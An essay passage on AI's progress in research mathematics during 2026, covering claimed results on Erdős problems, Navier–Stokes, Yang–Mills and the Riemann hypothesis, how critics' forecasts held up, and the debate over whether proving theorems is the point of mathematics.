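First Proof still resembled an exam. Its authors had already proved every lemma, so each question had a known solution, and they had cut the questions down to a manageable size. Seven months after the golds, the best systems could answer about half of this short exam on research-level material. That was more than the objection had led people to expect, but it was not yet research in the sense of answering a question whose answer nobody knew.

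### The problems of Paul Erdős

The problems Erdős left behind come with no guarantee that they can be solved. AI systems had solved some of the easier ones by January 2026. But a problem can stay open for decades because few people have tried it, and language models sometimes present a forgotten proof from the literature as new.

The unit distance problem was a more serious test. It asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives a number that grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that a language model had disproved the conjecture, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, which calls it the first somewhat famous problem to be solved this way. Buzzard responded on his blog, Xena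 Project, in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). He first asked whether anyone had formalised the counterexample in Lean, and at that point nobody had.

Epoch AI's test gives a better idea of how often such successes happen, because it counts the failures too. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 Erdős problems, or about 3 per cent, within a fixed budget. The same model solved nearly every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, where the answers are known. The two sets differ in other ways, and a mathematician given the same 68 problems and a modest budget might well solve none. Still, the gap suggests that the guarantee of a solution makes a large difference. Success on Tier 4 did not mean that AI could now answer most research questions.

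### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed a far more famous result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth under these equations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shown that such a flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

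OpenAI said about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese article based on reporting by Scientific American, adds that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and that formalising and checking the proof took another 17 hours. The paper is 166 pages long.

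If all the agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours between them. A machine's working time can therefore be four days or about a hundred years, depending on whether one counts elapsed time or the agents' combined hours, which is another reason not to measure research by time. It is also unclear whether using so many agents helped. Noam Brown of OpenAI guessed that cooperation between them might account for less than 10 per cent of the success, but nobody had run a proper comparison with fewer agents because it would cost too much.

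OpenAI's proof also has a mathematical limit, because it uses an external force acting on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, but mathematicians care more about whether a fluid can blow up without one, and the proof does not settle that.

OpenAI's result also started a dispute about where the ideas came from. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem using a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that mathematicians working on closely related results had used OpenAI's Codex for months, including with unpublished drafts. At first OpenAI said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models.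 On 10 September it said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the result, even through training. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the company denied all the allegations.

Experts who later read the proof found growing signs that it did not follow the route of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. These signs give some support to OpenAI's denial, since they make it less likely that the agents borrowed their rivals' central ideas. They also suggest that OpenAI had not understood its model's proof when it published it, as the mathematician Gonzalo Cao-Labora complained.

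Efforts to check OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result ran into problems from the start. On the first day, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, pointed out that OpenAI had announced its result on a call with reporters, while the rival mathematicians had published Lean formalisations. OpenAI also released a Lean proof, but on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that it did not correspond to the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

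The formal proof is therefore good evidence that OpenAI has solved the version with a force. The 166-page paper has much weaker support, because the Lean code does not verify its argument and mathematicians were still reviewing it in mid-October. The Clay Institute had not accepted either as a prize solution. Even this limited result is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines can only do puzzles, because nobody had known the answer or could have promised the agents that they would find one.

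### The October results

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. (Understanding AI gives 706 significant results, and IT之家 about 400.) Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians said it would take years just to digest the material.

The figure of 722 manuscripts is hard to interpret because a list of successes does not show how many problems a system tried and failed to solve. Terence Tao's worry about olympiad teams that silently withdraw applies here too. Epoch AI's score of 2 out of 68 is much less spectacular, but it is better evidence of how reliable a system is. If a fair share of the manuscripts survive checking, they do show that the successes were not confined to one or two lucky problems.

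Three more claims followed on 26 October. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which mathematicians had previously proved only up to dimension three. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. OpenAI released the model's output for both so that experts could start work on them.

The last concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem has two parts: to show that the theory is mathematically sound, and to show that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first part. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five outside physicists examined the claim. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory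 underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean formalisation of about a million lines matched the problem. They published this code but not the prose proof, which they did not claim to understand fully.

Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the result a "very important milestone". He said it built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban had developed in the 1980s, and thought that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the difficulty was the length of the work, which the machine carried out. Witten sees no similar starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". His guess is more useful than most objections to AI mathematics because it is about a specific problem, though he gives no date.

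### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Litt had used as his example, was proved on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing the proof he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, have real part 1/2. A proof sets the tightest possible limit on the error in the usual estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, observes that people claim proofs every year and that almost all are wrong. But Alpöge is a serious number theorist, and he had released the proof as Lean code that anyone could check.

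The following day, Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after applying four criteria:

1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code proves that statement and not an easier one. Two independent tools confirmed this.
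4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including some written by third parties in other programming languages.

The criteria came from a post on Buzzard's blog dated 12 November, eight days before the announcement, so nobody had adjusted them to suit this proof. The fourth criterion matters because Trail of Bits had shown in September that a bug could make Lean accept a false proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept false proofs if standard set theory is consistent.

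unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a report in Chinese, describes a separate check by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He confirmed that all 175,187 modules compile and that the main theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Those are conditions for the prize, and the delay is no sign of doubt about the proof. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, put his confidence at 98 or 99 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026).

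Alpöge and Buckmaster published a second result on the same day, a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can blow up with no external force. This claim is much less secure. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when the Hindustan Times article appeared, and nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean code encodes the right problem.

The Riemann proof was a joint effort. In a letter that Zvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he chose the line of attack and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His example of Claude's contribution is a single suggestion about theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length X, Claude proposed a chain of lifts of length √X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.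 He works for the company that makes Claude, and the account is his alone. But he also admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, which someone trying to claim the credit for himself would be unlikely to say.

Three of the four differences no longer support the objection in this case. Nobody could guarantee a solution, the problem had gone unsolved since 1859, and Lean checked the proof as a grader would. Litt had listed unclear rewards as an obstacle, but a proof checker largely removes it by showing clearly whether a formal argument of any length is valid.

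People still chose the questions. Riemann posed this one, Erdős posed the unit distance problem, and the Clay Institute selected the Millennium problems. None of the 2026 results described so far depended on a machine deciding what was worth proving, so they do not refute Silver's point.

Almost nobody foresaw the timing. Zvi reports that one week before the proof came, forecasters on Metaculus still expected it in 2035. In October Tao had suggested perhaps 2050, and The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that he thought a solution would need a new kind of AI and new mathematics. Superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Litt was right when he wrote in July 2025 that a proof was not clearly on the horizon, though one came only sixteen months later.

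### Who had said what would change their minds

The five questions apply to the critics of July and August 2025 as follows.

| Critic | Objected before the gold? | Treated failure as evidence? | Had an independent reason? | Named an outcome? | Honoured it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litt | Yes, in two bets | Yes, failure would have won him money | Yes | Yes, papers good enough for a top journal | Yes, and early |
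| Buzzard | Yes | Yes, he cited the lack of new ideas | Yes | Loosely | Partly |
| Riehl | No earlier statement known | Yes, she cited errors in her own field | Yes | Yes, for trusting a proof | Unknown |
| Marcus and Davis | Yes, about narrow benchmarks | Yes, they cited the lack of new theorems | Yes | Not for new research | Not applicable |

Litt has the best record of any critic in the debate. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, on terms set out in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025). For Besiroglu to win, AI would have to be capable by March 2030 of writing number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals. It would have to do so without detailed mathematical guidance and with no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would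 be the judge, and he said he would favour Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear. Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, so Litt could expect to profit only if the chance of AI succeeding was below 25 per cent.

Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt as saying in February that he expected to lose the bet and had misjudged what existing models could do. He conceded in early August, three and a half years before the deadline. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that OpenAI had just announced significant new results by its model Astra on several long-standing problems.

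He did not have to concede yet. No AI paper had appeared in the *Annals*, and he said the event he had bet on still had not happened. Even the later results do not clearly meet the terms. Navier–Stokes is not number theory, and its agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output, which would fit the budget only at 77 cents or less per million. The mathematician Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, puts the cost in the millions of dollars. Litt had also said that an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis should count, but Alpöge guided that one. (The proof did cost Litt another bet. In December 2024 he had wagered $200 at even odds that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026.)

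Litt still has reservations, which refine his earlier view. He had assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. By August he thought that the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do, and that their great strengths made up for human skills they lacked. In February he had asked whether a model could invent an important new concept, make an interesting definition or ask the right question. The 2026 results left this part of research untested. He has not attached a date or a bet to these questions, though, so he has committed himself to less than he did with his earlier claims.

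In May 2025 Buzzard thought AI was at least a year or two from reliably proving theorems on its own, and that nobody had yet seen a machine have a decisive new idea. His estimate was reasonable, given how many wrong proofs First Proof attracted nine months later. Claude's suggestion, as Alpöge describes it, may be a decisive new idea, but specialists will need time to judge how new it is.

His recent criticisms are about other things. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. That agrees with his earlier position, because Wiles's proof was already known. At the Royal Society in late October, he said that AI companies were doing only one part of the job. He had cared for years about how people check proofs, and the criteria on his blog helped to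 confirm the most famous AI proof so far, so he was not retreating to a new standard.

Riehl had written that she would never trust a proof from a language model that she could not verify herself, and that she wanted AI proofs to be formally verifiable, adding, "And we aren't quite there yet." The Riemann proof meets her condition for trust, at least for a reader who understands the formal statement and accepts the checkers. She did not say what a machine would have to do to answer her comparison of nine hours with nine years.

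Marcus and Davis wrote that only time would tell whether the golds mattered for research in general, but they were much less careful about Schmidt's forecast, which they called "pure fantasy". The forecast was probably wrong as stated. By July 2026 AI had resolved one fairly famous conjecture, and even in August Litt thought its best work covered only a small part of mathematics. But "pure fantasy" suggests that Schmidt was wrong by decades, and within sixteen months of that remark AI had played a leading part in proving the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus and Davis had also used the shortage of AI theorems as evidence against Schmidt, so by the same reasoning the theorems of 2026 must count in his favour.

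Bubeck had the opposite fault. He said only that the gold "may end up looking" like a moon landing, which no outcome could have proved wrong. The later breakthroughs make the comparison less absurd than it seemed, but they do not show that he had good grounds for it in July 2025. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on the gold-scoring model with Wei, gave a more useful reason to take the result seriously. She said the team had developed general methods for grading answers that are not single numbers and for working on hard problems for hours, and that OpenAI was already applying them beyond mathematics. Research also requires judging such answers and working on hard problems for a long time.

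## The objection that proving theorems is not the point of mathematics

Both the olympiad and the research results of 2026 tested AI on questions that people had chosen. Some mathematicians say that proofs were never the main product of their subject, which aims at understanding, and that both the gold-medal scores and the later theorems therefore miss the point. People who say this may be making any of three claims:

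- A proof is valuable only if it helps people understand mathematics.
- AI cannot build theories or choose good questions.
- The proofs that AI produces give people no understanding.

No AI result can refute the claim about value, because it concerns what people should care about. The claims about theory-building and understanding are factual, so evidence can count against them.

### What Thurston and Gowers wrote

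*On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), by the Fields medallist William Thurston, is the essay that mathematicians quote most often on this subject. Thurston started by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems. One of his examples was the computer proof by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who used a massive automatic calculation in the 1970s to show that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

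Thurston had also seen correct human proofs harm a field. As a young man he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field, though plenty of approachable questions remained. He blamed this on his papers, which were hard to learn from, and on a system that gives credit mainly for theorems. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put his effort into explaining how he thought and mailed notes to about 1,200 people, and that field thrived.

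Thurston had a reputation to defend, because he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, had used his work as an example of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they warned him against generalising from his own extraordinary powers to the needs of others. But Thurston never treated proof as optional. He denied wanting to weaken its standards and called the formalisation of mathematics by computer very worthwhile.

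Timothy Gowers's *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000) contrasts the view that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better with the view that the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. Most mathematicians would see some truth in both, but Gowers thought theory-builders such as Michael Atiyah leaned towards the first and problem-solvers such as Paul Erdős towards the second. He was defending the problem-solvers, who were then less fashionable. A mathematician who says that theorems were never the point is therefore taking one side of a disagreement within the profession.

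One of Gowers's examples shows how a problem can matter mainly for the method that solves it. Join every pair among 32 points with a red or a blue line. Can this be done so that no ten points have all their connecting lines in one colour? Erdős's idea was to toss a coin for each line. There are 64,512,240 ways to choose ten points, and each group has 45 lines, so the average number of single-coloured groups is

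64,512,240 × 2/2⁴⁵ ≈ 0.000004.

An average below 1 means that at least one colouring has no such group, and nobody has to find that colouring. Gowers wrote that the argument is famous because it opened the way to random methods throughout combinatorics. Anyone who learns it can solve problems that had seemed impossible. An AI proof could be judged by the same standard, by whether people who read it can then do something they couldn't do before.

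### Bessis on theorems as a proxy

David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, gave the fullest version of the objection in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), after AI had begun to solve research problems. He made his name by solving a well-known conjecture, but he thinks his real achievement was a definition that made the solution possible, which appeared in a paper he never submitted to a journal.

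Bessis argues that theorems used to be a reliable sign of new concepts, because people find proving so hard that they can't get far without inventing some. A machine may not need new concepts. Professional mathematicians have typically read less than 0.1 per cent of the literature, so a system trained on all of it can solve problems by connecting results that nobody had put together. He calls this stock of unnoticed connections "the Overhang".

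This gives a separate reason why a theorem might be weaker evidence of insight when a machine proves it than when a person does, much as a test score can mean less when the pupil was coached. But an episode from Bessis's own career weakens the argument. He invented a concept that felt like a stroke of genius, then discovered that essentially the same construction already existed in a distant branch of mathematics. He thinks a good language model might have spotted the resemblance before he knew where his work was leading. If so, inventing concepts also partly involves connecting existing ideas.

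Bessis admits that mathematicians measured human ability by problem-solving for millennia, and that it now sounds like an excuse to say the real goal is understanding ("the optics are horrible"). In his defence, he had already quoted Thurston on understanding as the goal in a book he wrote five years earlier.

Bessis also thought the leading companies would probably solve all ten problems if First Proof set an equally hard batch a year later. He imagined a company spending billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a Lean proof of two million lines, and he urged mathematicians to say beforehand whatever they would want to say afterwards. He did not expect events to happen exactly that way, but the proof that came in November ran to 17 million lines. Whatever its faults, his objection predates that proof, so he did not invent it as an excuse.

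### Value, credit and ability

*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) states the claim about value most starkly, arguing that even a perfectly sound AI proof "would be of no value at all" except insofar as it contributes to the shared activity of mathematicians. Thurston had applied much the same standard to people, writing that one person's theorems are wasted if nobody else learns them. The claim therefore doesn't hold AI to a double standard, but it also doesn't address what AI can do.

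Matt Baker treats the value of mathematics and the ability of AI as separate questions. In his post of 10 September 2026, two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he wrote that the main point of mathematics is to improve human understanding, but he also expected AI to become as creative as the best living mathematicians, or much more so. He thinks his colleagues have never agreed on what they value and have long used theorems as a stand-in for other things.

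Baker quotes Terence Tao's related worry that a premature solution by AI, especially one whose makers keep the process secret, could set mathematics back. Tao's reason is that people pose most problems in pure mathematics because the effort to solve them develops the field. Thurston's experience with foliations makes this prediction plausible. If people abandon an area after AI solves its main problem, Tao will have been right about that area.

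Other writers use the claim that proving theorems is not the point of mathematics to answer forecasts about what AI will be able to do. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) objects that the fear of replacement rests on the "mistaken belief" that mathematics is mainly for proving theorems. The essay is right that proofs alone do not justify Tsimerman's forecast. But he also predicted that AI would produce conjectures and definitions, which matter more if theorems are not the point.

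Gowers (2026) raised the question of credit in a blog post, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*. He imagined a mathematician solving a major problem through a long exchange with a language model. The mathematician plays a useful guiding role, but the model does the technical work and has the main ideas. Gowers did not think people would regard this as a major achievement of the mathematician.

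He published this in May, six months before the Riemann proof. Under his test, credit for that proof depends on whether the line of attack, which Levent Alpöge says he chose, was one of the main ideas. The thought experiment denies the mathematician credit only by supposing that the machine had the ideas, so sceptics cannot use it to deny credit to both.

### Whether people learn anything from AI proofs

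The same post contains good evidence that they can. If you add members of a set of k whole numbers h at a time in every possible way, with repeats allowed, the number of different totals depends on the set. Mel Nathanson had asked how large the whole numbers need to be for every achievable count of totals to occur. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found sets that work, but their largest numbers grew exponentially with k.

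Some of his sets were built from sequences such as 0, 1, 4, 16, 64, in which each number after 1 is four times the one before. This produces a controlled number of coincidences, where different sums have the same total, such as 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0. ChatGPT took numbers whose sums had no accidental coincidences and added four times each number to the set. This gives about half as many useful coincidences, and the numbers grow only as fast as a fixed power of k.

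Rajagopal called the result "half a geometric series squeezed into a polynomial interval". He said he would have been very proud to find the idea after a week or two, and that as far as he could tell it was completely original. Gowers, who says he contributed no mathematics, judged the result worthy of a chapter in a combinatorics PhD.

Quanta Magazine reports two more cases. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and his colleagues asked a system based on Google's Gemini to prove a simple case of something they had noticed in algebraic geometry. Vakil said the proof "made clear a structure that was not obvious at the time", and from it they saw how the general argument should go. Another group used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to study ways of shuffling a deck of cards, and it produced about 50 lines of code. The mathematicians noticed that the code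 became far shorter when the number of cards was a power of two, and worked out that it was describing enormous higher-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked it to find and people had missed for 50 years.

The claim that AI output gives people no understanding is therefore false. But these examples were chosen because they succeeded, and in each one an expert who already knew the problem interpreted the output. Daniel Litt, whom Bessis quotes, found many of the correct First Proof solutions very poorly written. He wrote that human authors often invent useful objects and terms as they go, while the models "usually just plow ahead". *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) notes that AI texts often lack the overview a reader needs to decide whether an argument is worth the time. It also reports that no expert had volunteered to check a substantial number of the AI solutions on the main website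 for Erdős problems. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), nobody was known to have read the whole Navier–Stokes paper.

*Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) makes a forecast that fits both kinds of evidence. In this forecast, people may reuse and teach some machine-made methods, but certified, esoteric proofs will be far more numerous, and human understanding will lag far behind.

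It is too early to judge the largest proofs by how few people understand them. Thurston recalled that seminars spent three weeks going through one section of his notes in detail, and few people worked through the harder parts until much later. A fair test of the Riemann proof would be whether, in a few years, number theorists use Claude's chain of theta lifts on other problems.

### Tests for theories and questions

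The claim that AI cannot build theories or choose good questions is the hardest to test. *First Proof* (2026) divides research into choosing questions, developing theories and proving answers, and tests only the proofs. In June, *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) called conjectures and definitions at least as important as proofs, but said its team had no concrete proposals for measuring how well AI produces them.

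*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) proposes a test in which an AI system that knows only linear algebra must study data about solid shapes and come up with two definitions of the Euler characteristic and a meaningful connection between them. The usual definition is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, while a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, because it has a hole. Finding such a quantity unprompted would be real concept formation. But the researchers already knew that this concept was worth finding, so the test has the same weakness as an olympiad problem, and it can't show whether a machine would recognise an important concept that nobody had recognised before.

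Bessis's essay contains a more practical test, though he does not present it as one. The start-up Math Inc had produced a 200,000-line Lean formalisation of Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing, and the volunteers who maintain Mathlib were angry. The code was correct, but other people could not easily build on it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich uses "canonization" for the missing step of rewriting a one-off formalisation as general, reusable library material, often with better definitions. Bessis rated leading models' ability to do this at barely above zero. Anyone could check that by counting how much AI-written material Mathlib accepts and how often later work relies on it.

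Bessis's explicit proposal, a "Mathematical Intelligence Scale" like the levels used for self-driving cars, is worse. It would let a company whose system solved the next First Proof announce that it had reached level 3 out of 10. He doesn't define the levels, and he would like the top ones to seem out of reach. Mathematicians could then decide what level 4 means as systems improve, and so keep changing the standard. Bessis concedes that machines will probably surpass people in every part of mathematical creativity one day, but he gives no way to tell when they have.

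Gowers was more tentative. In some areas mathematicians start from a circle of ideas and see where it leads, which requires telling interesting observations from dull ones. He wrote that it was not obvious how good language models would be at this, and that his comments would almost certainly be out of date within months. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), by contrast, asserts that only a human mind can see which field of mathematics suits a new domain of science, but offers no test of this claim.

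*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes the most definite prediction, a postulate that an automatic prover will fail to prove most theorems whose present proofs depend on mathematical theories. Its author says that if he is wrong, mathematicians would know that important statements are true without knowing why, and would "have to rethink what mathematics is". The Riemann proof is evidence against the postulate, but it isn't conclusive because a mathematician guided the work.

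### Would mathematicians accept the same standard?

The objection does very well on two of the five questions, because Thurston made it three decades before the gold and drew his reasons from human mathematics.

The way mathematicians have judged one another weakens this objection. Baker points out that hiring and prize committees have long used publications in prestigious journals to measure mathematical ability. People who could not prove good theorems did not get the jobs. A mathematician who judged candidates this way, and now says that proving theorems is no evidence of a machine's ability, needs an argument like Bessis's for treating people and machines differently.

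The claim that proving theorems was never the point of mathematics will be hard to believe if mathematicians go on ranking one another by theorems. Bessis wants them to give up the convention that definitions earn no credit and explanation counts against the author. Baker expects good exposition to be valued more in future. He also sees a consensus emerging among journal editors that they should judge a paper's mathematics and not how much of it AI wrote, which leaves hiring committees to find another way to assess the author.

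Few of these critics have named an outcome that would satisfy them. Baker doesn't need to, since he already expects AI to match human creativity. The critics who doubt that AI can build theories do need to, but apart from the postulate about provers they have proposed few tests that a machine could pass or fail. So we have almost no basis yet for judging whether they would keep their word.
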